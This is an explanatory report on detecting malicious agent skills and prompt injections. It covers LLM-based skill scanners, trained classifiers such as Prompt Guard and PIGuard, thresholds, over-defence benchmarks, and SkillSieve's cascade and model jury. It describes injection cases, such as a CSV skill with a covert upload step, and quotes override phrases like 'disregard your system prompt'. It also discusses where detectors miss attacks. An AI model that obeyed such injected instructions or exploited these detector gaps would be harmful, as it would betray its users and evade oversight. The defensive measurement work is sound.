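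Skill-vetter's false alarms also reflect its instructions. Of its 707 wrong findings in the sample, 297 concerned credentials or local state, which several of its 14 warning signs cover. Another 107 concerned files the agent couldn't fully inspect. The page advises against installing a skill when in doubt, which may encourage a model to treat missing information as a danger.

### The choice of model

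A scanner can perform very differently when its language model is changed, and no model was best in every scanner. SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard had their highest F1 with GPT-5.4, but skill-scanner and skill-vetter had their lowest with it. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 in skill-vetter raised recall by less than two percentage points but raised the false positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8%.

Differences on a single dataset can be even larger. On the 95 malicious skills in MalWild, recall varied as follows:

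| Scanner | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 91.6% | 92.6% | 38.9% |
| SkillSpector | 48.4% | 77.9% | 98.9% |
| skill-vetter | 87.4% | 90.5% | 66.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 72.6% | 9.5% | 47.4% |

AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 missed nine tenths of these attacks but caught 79.8% of attacks across all seven datasets. Yang and colleagues explain that malicious and benign skills from hubs share many behaviours, while benchmark authors tend to insert attacks that stand out. MalWild is especially hard because all 34 of its benign skills had originally been labelled malicious.

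Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested AI-Infra-Guard with nine models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark they also created. They kept the audit instructions the same and changed only the model. Recall stayed between 94.9% and 99.7%, but the false positive rate ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, 0.985.

On a sample from the same benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.933 for AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4, compared with 0.974 in the developers' test. The two teams used different selections of skills and may have counted borderline verdicts differently. Either way, a hub that changes the model behind its scanner has to measure the scanner's error rates again.

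### Different verdicts on the same skill

An LLM chooses each word partly at random, so scanning an unchanged skill twice can produce different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but even at zero, small numerical differences in how the computer processes requests can still change the output. Yang and colleagues cite a measurement in which 14% of skill-scanner's verdicts changed over five runs at temperature zero.

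They also scanned all seven datasets three times with Qwen3.6 and counted the skills that didn't get the same verdict every time:

| Scanner | Lowest share on any dataset | Highest share on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| skill-vetter | 2.5% | 33.3% |
| SkillSpector | 11.7% | 57.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 11.2% | 64.3% |

All four maximums occurred on MalWild. To see how unstable the worst result is, suppose that a scanner blocks a skill with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that three runs don't all agree is:

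1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

The chance of mixed verdicts is highest, at 75%, when *p* is one half, so tossing a coin for every skill would give mixed verdicts on about 75% of them. AI-Infra-Guard gave mixed verdicts on 83 of 129 skills (64.3%). Yang and colleagues had turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning for this scanner because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds. Turning it off may have made the verdicts less stable.

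F1 barely reflects changes in a scanner's individual verdicts between runs. It varied little over the three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in 23 of 28 combinations of scanner and dataset. If a scanner's second run misses one attack that the first run caught but catches another that the first run missed, the totals stay the same. The average F1 is then a fair description of the scanner, but the scanner can still reject an author's harmless skill one day and accept it the next.

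Cisco's skill-scanner offers a consensus mode as a partial remedy. It runs the LLM several times and keeps only the findings that appear in most runs. Three runs cost about three times as much in model fees as one, and they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Cost per scan

Yang and colleagues estimated costs from what providers charge for each model:

| Scanner | Tokens per skill | Seconds per skill | Cost per skill |
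|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 8,200–11,300 | 22–69 | $0.0004–$0.031 |
| SkillSpector | 49,300–73,200 | 21–160 | $0.003–$0.162 |
| skill-vetter | 95,400–175,600 | 70–137 | $0.001–$0.506 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 169,500–306,200 | 110–271 | $0.005–$0.553 |

Skill-scanner uses the fewest tokens because it sends a single prompt, while the others call the model repeatedly. The model's price affects the cost of a scan even more than the number of tokens does. GPT-5.4 was the most expensive of the three models in all four scanners, although it used the fewest tokens in three of them. For the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub, one full scan would cost about $34 with the cheapest combination of scanner and model and $47,000 with the most expensive.

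Using more money, tokens or time didn't produce better verdicts. Skill-vetter cost over 400 times as much per skill with GPT-5.4 as with Qwen3.6, yet its F1 was lower with GPT-5.4. Across the twelve combinations of scanner and model, the rank correlation with F1 was −0.23 for tokens and −0.35 for time. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that combinations that used more always scored higher, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Twelve combinations are too few to conclude that using more tokens or time lowers F1, but there is no sign here that it raises F1.

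### Changing the instructions

Some of the wrong dismissals rest on reasoning that better instructions might correct, so Yang and colleagues added two sets of instructions to skill-vetter. One, discussed earlier, explains when sensitive operations are harmless. The other addresses the agent's reasons for letting attacks through by telling it to judge written instructions by what would happen if someone followed them, to count delayed harm, and to assess the skill as supplied, not as it would be after a repair.

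The researchers tested the new prompt on skills that they hadn't used in their analysis of errors. These came from MalSkillBench, SkillTrustBench and SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark that was new to the study. The table gives averages over three runs, before and after the change:

| Test set | Model | Missed attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench (150 malicious) | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
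| | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench (150 malicious) | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
| SkillSafetyBench (154 malicious) | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.496 → 0.723 |

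F1 rose in eight of the nine settings. On SkillTrustBench the improvement came from fewer false alarms, since the number of missed attacks hardly changed. GPT-5.4 improved on all three test sets. On MalSkillBench this also came mainly from fewer false alarms, but on SkillSafetyBench it came mainly from catching more attacks.

The new benchmark was much harder. Even with the improved prompt, skill-vetter missed about a fifth of the benchmark's attacks with GPT-5.4, two fifths with DeepSeek-V4 and three quarters with Qwen3.6. The number missed with DeepSeek-V4 varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 22. With Qwen3.6, the agent missed slightly more attacks than before, and F1 fell.

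The instructions against dismissing attacks apply only after the agent has identified one, so they can't help when the model fails to identify the attack. Yang and colleagues didn't break down the misses on SkillSafetyBench by cause, so it's unclear whether Qwen3.6 failed to identify those attacks or identified them and then dismissed them.

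## How do trained classifiers detect malicious prompts?

The LLM-based scanners described so far need between 20 seconds and several minutes per skill. A hub can wait that long before it publishes a skill, but an agent can't pause for 20 seconds every time it opens an email. For prompts, developers therefore use classifiers trained on labelled examples, which score a piece of text in milliseconds. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) measured about 15 milliseconds per prompt for their trained classifier and 7.9 seconds for the LLM GPT-4o.

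### Short texts without a stated purpose

A prompt here means any text that reaches the model while it works, such as a user's message, a web page or the output of a tool. It is usually shorter than a skill and comes with less context. A scanner can compare a skill's contents with its description, though the author may have lied in the description. A prompt classifier usually receives only the text, so a request to forward a customer list looks the same whether a manager or a thief sent it.

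Meta, the company behind the Llama models, narrowed what its classifier detects. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions. The second version, from April 2025, has only the labels "benign" and "malicious". *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that trying to detect such a broad range of text produced too many false positives when the classifier had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. According to the model card for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, a prompt now counts as malicious if it is an explicit attempt to override the model's earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed.

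The upload step in the CSV skill falls outside this definition because it adds a task without overriding anything. A classifier that applied the definition perfectly would not flag it.

Chennabasappa and colleagues supply the missing context with a separate LLM check, AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. They tested AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2 on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. Without a defence, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck. But AlignmentCheck was slower and lowered the share of tasks that the agents completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, while Prompt Guard 2 lowered it only to 47.0%. All the attacks in these runs were of a single type.

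### From labelled examples to a score

Developers first collect attacks and benign text. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets into a labelled corpus of 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections. The public attacks rarely came in formats such as emails or CSV files, so the researchers had an LLM write 435 more examples in those formats.

The next step is usually to fine-tune a small language model, which means continuing the training of a model that has already learned the general patterns of a language. Prompt Guard and InjecGuard both start from versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that analyses text but doesn't write it. For each example, the model outputs a probability *p* that the text is malicious, and the training program calculates a loss:

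loss = −log *p* for an attack, and −log(1 − *p*) for a benign text

An attack with a *p* of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, while one with a *p* of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The program goes through the examples several times, adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Meta adds a penalty that discourages the model from fitting the benign training examples too closely, which improves the model's precision on unfamiliar text.

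Both classifiers read at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at once. Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the segments in parallel, but false alarms then add up across segments, as they do across a scanner's rules. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments could wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless documents that are ten segments long.

A linear probe is an alternative to fine-tuning. As an LLM processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, took the 4,096 activations that the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces at the end of the user's message, and fitted a simple formula to them:

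score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** contains one weight for each of them, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets only **w** and *b* and leaves the LLM unchanged, so a probe adds very little computation if the application already runs that LLM. The developer needs access to the activations, which companies that offer a model only over the internet generally don't provide. A developer using such a model can instead run a small open model alongside it and probe that model.

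Fomin compared the probe with Prompt Guard 2 on a collection of 105,000 prompts, always testing the probe on a dataset that he had left out of its training. The probe's threshold here is 0.9:

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training) | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Injections in documents, emails and other outside data | 37.3% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 68.7% |
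| Benign prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The probe caught more jailbreaks and injections, but it also flagged about nine times as many benign prompts. In a separate comparison at equal false positive rates, Fomin found that the probe still caught more injections in outside data.

### Choosing a threshold

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody chooses a threshold above which the application blocks the text. This is the prompt classifier's equivalent of a block rule. Suppose that a classifier gives five attacks the scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, and five harmless prompts the scores 0.85, 0.40, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01:

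| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. No threshold here catches every attack without blocking a harmless prompt, because one harmless prompt scores higher than three of the attacks.

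Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. In the example, the attack scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. On Meta's private test set, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, but it caught just 21.2% of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts. The second version's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.998, yet it caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

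A classifier's default threshold may not suit a given application. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that one detector's recall rose from 63.8% at its default threshold of 0.9 to 86.8% at a threshold calculated from the detector's scores, while the false positive rate rose only slightly. The researchers chose the new threshold after seeing the test results, so the gain could be smaller on new data. A default threshold can also be too low. A developer who adapted the classifier PIGuard for other software recommends in *PIGuard onnx* raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 because the default blocks too much benign text.

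An LLM that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Fomin tried four wordings of the prompt for an LLM judge, and its recall on injections in outside data ranged from 11% to 93%. The false positive rate was 1.4% for the wording with the lowest recall and 18.9% for the one with the highest.

### Over-defence

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks in its training data from the benign text. If the word "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare elsewhere, the word alone may push a score over the threshold. Li and Liu used the term over-defence for flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. In one of their examples, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning, and a classifier from the security company Protect AI labels the question an injection.

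In 2024 they built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, and calculated the difference for each word *w*:

Δr(*w*) = R_b(*w*) − R_m(*w*)

R_b is the word's rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank in the attacks, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A large difference means the word is much more typical of attacks. An LLM and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words from the list. The LLM then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

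The results in 2024 were poor. The middle column gives the share of NotInject that each detector wrongly flagged, and the last column its recall on separate sets of attacks:

| Detector | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
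| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general classifier for harmful content, scored close to perfect on NotInject but missed more than two thirds of the attacks in other tests.

To reduce over-defence in InjecGuard, Li and Liu trained it normally, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had an LLM write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens and retrained the model from scratch with the texts included. The share of NotInject test sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while recall rose slightly. However, they used the same LLM and much the same method to produce the extra training texts and the test sentences, so the improvement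 may be smaller on text that people write.

More recent detectors do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several general safety classifiers, grouped by the number of suspicious words in each sentence. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. The same rate rose from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none of the sentences. Each group has only 113 sentences, so even Granite's 10.6% represents 12 mistakes.

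### PIDS-Bench

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested over-defence more broadly by comparing seven detectors. They trained three of these themselves on 27,093 prompts: a simple statistical model that weights words and word pairs, and fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and DeBERTa, two small language models. Two others are ready-made injection classifiers, one from Protect AI and the other a different developer's model, which they call DeBERTa-PI. The last two are Prompt Guard 2 and a small version of Llama Guard 3, which the researchers treat as general safety classifiers.

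The main test conditions were:

| Condition | Test data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,918 prompts, 53% of them attacks, from the same sources as the training data |
| Over-defence | 1,472 harmless prompts on topics such as security and instructions for AI models |
| Altered | 405 attacks with altered text |
| New subjects | 2,000 prompts on medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks |
| New formats | 1,998 prompts in three unfamiliar formats, half of them attacks |

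All results below use a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's default verdict. Results for the models that Shire and Kim trained are averages over five training runs. FPR stands for false positive rate.

| Detector | Ordinary: F1 | Over-defence: FPR | Altered: recall | New subjects: F1 | New formats: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.966 | 40.9% | 96.5% | 0.951 | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 98.8% | 0.889 | 78.3% |
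| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 38.2% | 98.7% | 0.960 | 81.1% |
| Protect AI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 90.6% | 0.910 | 45.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 97.0% | 0.795 | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.1% | 32.3% | 0.190 | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 18.0% | 48.4% | 0.792 | 22.2% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 on ordinary prompts and flagged only 1.2% of the benign ones, but it flagged 38.2% of the benign prompts in the over-defence set. That set is deliberately difficult, so the 38.2% isn't an estimate of how often the model would err in everyday use. The labels appear sound, because two people independently checked 200 of the prompts and disagreed about whether a prompt was benign in only one case.

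The first three detectors' high recall on altered attacks is less impressive than it looks, because their training data included the same kinds of alterations. The new formats mainly increased false alarms, although many of the harmless prompts used to test them were already likely to be flagged because they came from the over-defence set. DeBERTa flagged 72% of these prompts when they were formatted as JSON, which tools often use to return data to an agent.

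A classifier can make opposite errors on different new subjects, and averaging the results can hide this. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks phrased in programming terms. On legal texts, it caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts, a rate that varied widely between training runs.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the over-defence problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three models and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The lowest flagging rates at that F1 were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-statistics model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the over-defence set a score of at least 0.9, which puts those prompts with the most obvious attacks rather than near the borderline.

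Classifiers can mistake harmless prompts for attacks partly because of individual words. In the statistical model, "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" all count strongly towards an attack, and a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.72. Grammar also matters, as DeBERTa flagged 59% of the harmless public prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a", compared with 25% of the others.

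Shire and Kim also tried retraining their models with 419 additional harmless prompts about security. The over-defence set has two parts, 600 prompts that the researchers wrote and 872 that they selected by topic from public collections, and retraining helped almost only with the first part:

| Model | Written by the researchers | From public collections |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
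| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The extra training prompts resembled the ones the researchers had written, so the models learned to accept that style but not to recognise harmless text in general. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference to the public part. The result gives some reason to doubt that InjecGuard's progress on NotInject carries over to real users, though Shire and Kim didn't test InjecGuard. They also didn't test training prompts from sources like the public collections, which might work better.

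When attacks are rare, most of DeBERTa's alerts are false, despite its low false positive rate on ordinary prompts. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, Shire and Kim calculate a precision of 7%, or about 13 false alarms for each attack caught.

### Prompt Guard and PIGuard today

As of August 2026, Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still presented the second version of Prompt Guard as current, and Meta told developers there to switch to it. Many may not have switched, since Meta's download page for the first version, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026.

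The version matters because the first one flags so much harmless text. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested a model listed as PromptGuard on ordinary prompts, and it flagged every benign item. This resembles the first version's behaviour in 2024, whereas Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of benign prompts in Fomin's test.

Prompt Guard 2 has the opposite weakness and misses many attacks. It caught 36.9% of the ordinary attacks in PIDS-Bench and 37.3% of Fomin's injections in outside data, far below the 97.5% that Meta reports. Meta's test contains explicit jailbreak techniques, which the model is designed to detect, while the independent tests also include attacks that don't openly try to override instructions. Shire and Kim also used only the default verdict, and the model might have caught more attacks at a lower threshold.

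Which classifier ranks higher can depend on the test. Meta compared classifiers on AgentDojo with thresholds that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks, and Protect AI's classifier prevented 22.2%. In PIDS-Bench, Protect AI's classifier caught 85.8% of the ordinary attacks, more than twice as many as Prompt Guard 2. In Fomin's test, however, Protect AI's classifier caught only 8% of the injections in outside data. A developer who uses one of these tests to pick a classifier needs to know which attacks the test covers.

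*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in July 2025, describes the PIGuard classifier, formerly called InjecGuard. There is less independent evidence about this classifier. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested it as InjecGuard and reported an accuracy below 80%, compared with 95% for Llama Guard. That test includes requests for harmful content, which injection classifiers aren't trained to detect, so the result is weak evidence of how well PIGuard detects injections.

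Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on data from the application that will use it. This gives the classifier some of the context that a bare prompt lacks, since a security help desk and a recipe site receive very different harmless text. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) similarly generated attacks and harmless prompts for particular contexts. A classifier trained on this data produced far fewer false positives and false negatives on their own tests, and they report that it also did well on outside benchmarks. Researchers have also trained text detectors on skills. Results for both skill and prompt classifiers depend heavily on whether the test data comes from the same sources as the training data, which a later section examines.

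## Why combine stages and let several models vote?

Static rules cost nothing per scan but block many harmless skills, while an LLM agent can take minutes and cost up to $0.55 per skill. A cascade runs the cheap method on every skill and the expensive one only on skills that still look suspicious. Some cascades end with a jury, in which several models judge the same skill and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a detector that combines a cascade with a jury, and reports results for each stage.

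### What a cascade saves and what it can lose

Each stage of a cascade either clears a skill or passes it on. With three stages, the expected cost per skill is:

E(C) = c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃c₃)

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the stages, p₂ is the share of all skills that reach the second stage, and p₃ is the share of those that go on to the third. SkillSieve's first stage runs on the user's own machine at almost no cost and passes on about 14% of skills. For these, the later stages cost about $0.04 per skill on average:

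0 + 0.14 × $0.04 ≈ $0.006

Hou and Yang estimate that scanning the 49,592 skills in an April 2026 ClawHub archive with SkillSieve would cost $297, compared with $496 if a single LLM read every skill once. Sending every skill through SkillSieve's later stages would cost nearly $2,000. The saving shrinks when more skills look suspicious. In SkillSieve's test set, the first stage sent 41% of the skills to the later stages, which would raise the average cost per skill to about $0.017.

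The drawback of this saving is that a later stage can't catch a malicious skill that an earlier one has cleared. If three stages each flag 95% of the malicious skills they receive, the cascade catches only 0.95³, or about 86%. A false alarm in the first stage costs only about $0.04 if a later stage corrects it. Developers therefore tune the first stage for recall and accept many false alarms there.

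The first stage can be a trained model instead of a set of rules. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents one and compares it with other methods at a fixed recall of 99%. At that recall, the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless skills than a simple word-based classifier and every prompted LLM in the comparison.

### SkillSieve's three layers

Layer 1 applies about 60 text rules for threats such as credential theft, concealed code and prompt injection. It parses Python, Bash and JavaScript scripts and counts operations that involve the system, the network or environment variables. It also compares the skill's name with those of the 100 most popular skills, because attackers often imitate them. Finally, it measures features of the text in SKILL.md, such as the number of outside addresses and the frequency of urgent words like "immediately". A weighted formula combines these results into a score from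 0 to 1, and SkillSieve clears every skill below 0.3. On a $440 single-board computer, Layer 1 processed the whole archive in 31 minutes.

In Layer 2, an LLM, Kimi 2.5, answers four separate questions about each remaining skill:

| Sub-task | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Do the instructions match the stated purpose? | 0.35 |
| Permission justification | Does the purpose require the requested access? | 0.25 |
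| Covert behaviour | Do the instructions conceal anything or bypass safety checks? | 0.25 |
| Cross-file consistency | Do the scripts and commands match SKILL.md? | 0.15 |

Each answer includes a risk score from 0 to 1. SkillSieve multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and passes the skill to the jury if the total is at least 0.4. No sub-task can reach 0.4 alone, because the largest weight is 0.35. A skill called auto-updater-nlt3m scored 0.95 for cross-file consistency because its instructions called for outside programs while its script folder was empty, but that score adds only 0.14 to the total.

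However, moderate scores on all four questions can be enough to escalate a skill. A cryptocurrency wallet skill handles private keys and contacts exchanges, so it looks slightly risky in several ways. About a third of Layer 2's false positives were wallet skills or other skills for decentralised finance. Hou and Yang suggest escalating a skill only if at least one of the four scores is high.

The jury in Layer 3 consists of GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which come from three different companies. Each model inspects the skill and the evidence from the earlier layers, then votes independently. A unanimous vote is final. If the jurors disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again. SkillSieve then treats the skill as malicious if at least two jurors vote that way. If only one does, it holds the skill for a person to review, so it clears a skill only when no juror's final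 vote is malicious.

A model would read the CSV skill's upload instruction only if the skill scored at least 0.3 in Layer 1, and a plain sentence and one outside address may not add up to that. If the skill reached Layer 2, the questions about intent and permissions would be well suited to catching it. A score of 0.8 on each would give a total of 0.48, enough to send it to the jury.

### Following 390 skills through the layers

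Hou and Yang tested SkillSieve on 390 skills that people had reviewed, 55 malicious and 335 benign:

| Stage | Malicious skills still flagged | Benign skills still flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Layer 1 | 55 | 106 | 34.2% | 0.509 |
| After Layer 2 | 55 | 28 | 66.3% | 0.797 |
| After the jury | 52 | 5 | 91.2% | 0.929 |

Layer 2 cleared 78 harmless skills and no malicious ones. The jury cleared another 23 harmless skills but also 3 malicious ones, which lowered recall from 100% to 94.5%.

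Layer 1 has perfect recall partly because Hou and Yang set its threshold using the same test set. They chose 0.3 because the lowest-scoring malicious skill in that set scored 0.35. An attack from elsewhere could easily score lower.

An outside test suggests that this happens. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillSieve on 556 cases from SkillTrustBench. SkillSieve wrongly flagged only 0.6% of the harmless skills, but it caught just 55.4% of those labelled malicious or suspicious. Among the skills missed by SkillSieve or another cascade, AgentSkillsScanner, static filters had cleared over 97% before they reached a model. Many of the missed skills were merely suspicious, with insecure code or risky dependencies, whereas SkillSieve is designed to detect malicious intent. Its low recall is therefore partly a disagreement about what to flag.

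Hou and Yang also tried SkillSieve on 52 packages for Feishu, a workplace platform from ByteDance. Layer 1 flagged 14, nearly twice the share it flagged in the ClawHub archive, often because of harmless text. Its rule for delayed attacks matched timestamps in the documentation, and its rule for prompt injection matched an example of text that a mail skill was supposed to block. Layer 2 cleared 13 of the 14 and kept the flag on one that stored a password in a plain text file. This is good evidence that an LLM can correct the rules' false alarms on unfamiliar material, but the test couldn't measure recall because it included no known attacks.

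A cascade can also reject some skills without sending them to an LLM. In a variant of SkillSieve, a trained classifier immediately rejects any skill to which it assigns at least a 0.98 probability of being malicious. This reduced the number of test skills that needed an LLM from 161 to 109 without changing recall, but false positives rose from 5 to 7. Hou and Yang warn that the reduction in LLM use may be smaller for skills from new authors.

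### When a majority beats a single juror

The usual argument for a jury goes back to a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

Take three jurors who each misjudge 10% of skills. The majority is wrong if exactly two jurors err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

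3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority therefore errs on 2.8% of skills instead of 10%. With five such jurors, the rate would be 0.9%. But if the three jurors always err on the same skills, the majority also errs on 10%, and the hub pays for three jurors without getting better accuracy than one would give.

Voting increases the share of missed attacks when each model is more likely to miss an attack than catch it. If three models each miss 60% of an unusual kind of attack and their errors are independent, the majority vote misses about 65%.

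SkillSieve's jury has a stricter rule than a majority. The 83 skills that reached it had these outcomes:

| Outcome | Skills |
|---|---|
| Jurors agreed at once | 76 |
| Jurors agreed after the debate | 3 |
| Two still voted safe, one malicious | 4 |

Because SkillSieve clears a skill only if all three jurors agree, each of the three missed attacks fooled all of them. If their errors were independent and each juror missed a share *m* of the malicious skills, the chance that all three missed the same one would be *m*³. To produce 3 misses out of 55, *m* would have to be about 0.38:

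*m*³ = 3/55, so *m* ≈ 0.38

If jurors that unreliable made independent errors, they would disagree on 3*m*(1 − *m*), or about 71%, of the malicious skills, which is 39 of the 55. The jurors disagreed on only 7 of all 83 skills, harmless ones included, so independent errors are a very poor explanation for the misses. More likely, the three models shared a weakness, or evidence from the earlier layers led them all to the same mistake.

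The debate between jurors may have spread some of these errors. Three skills got a unanimous verdict only after the jurors had read one another's evidence, and the published counts don't show whether any of the three were among the missed attacks. If any were, a juror had voted "malicious" and then switched to agree with the others, so the error would still be shared, but through discussion.

The jury was also tested on only 55 attacks. It missed 3, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, even on skills like these.

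### How often language models err together

Researchers measure shared errors with a correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 if two models err on exactly the same items. No study mentioned here measured this correlation for verdicts on skills, but several measured it for other judging tasks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average error correlation on the main dataset was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* jurors with an average correlation ρ are worth:

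effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With a correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators had disagreed.

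Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using leading models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

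Mixing strong models with weaker open ones made the votes more independent, but that helps only if the added models are accurate enough. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. On one dataset, adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-model jury of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

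Jurors' errors are most correlated when the jurors are copies of the same model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), two of whom developed SkillSieve, ran the same model several times with moderate randomness. The correlation between the runs' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for versions of Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for versions of MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

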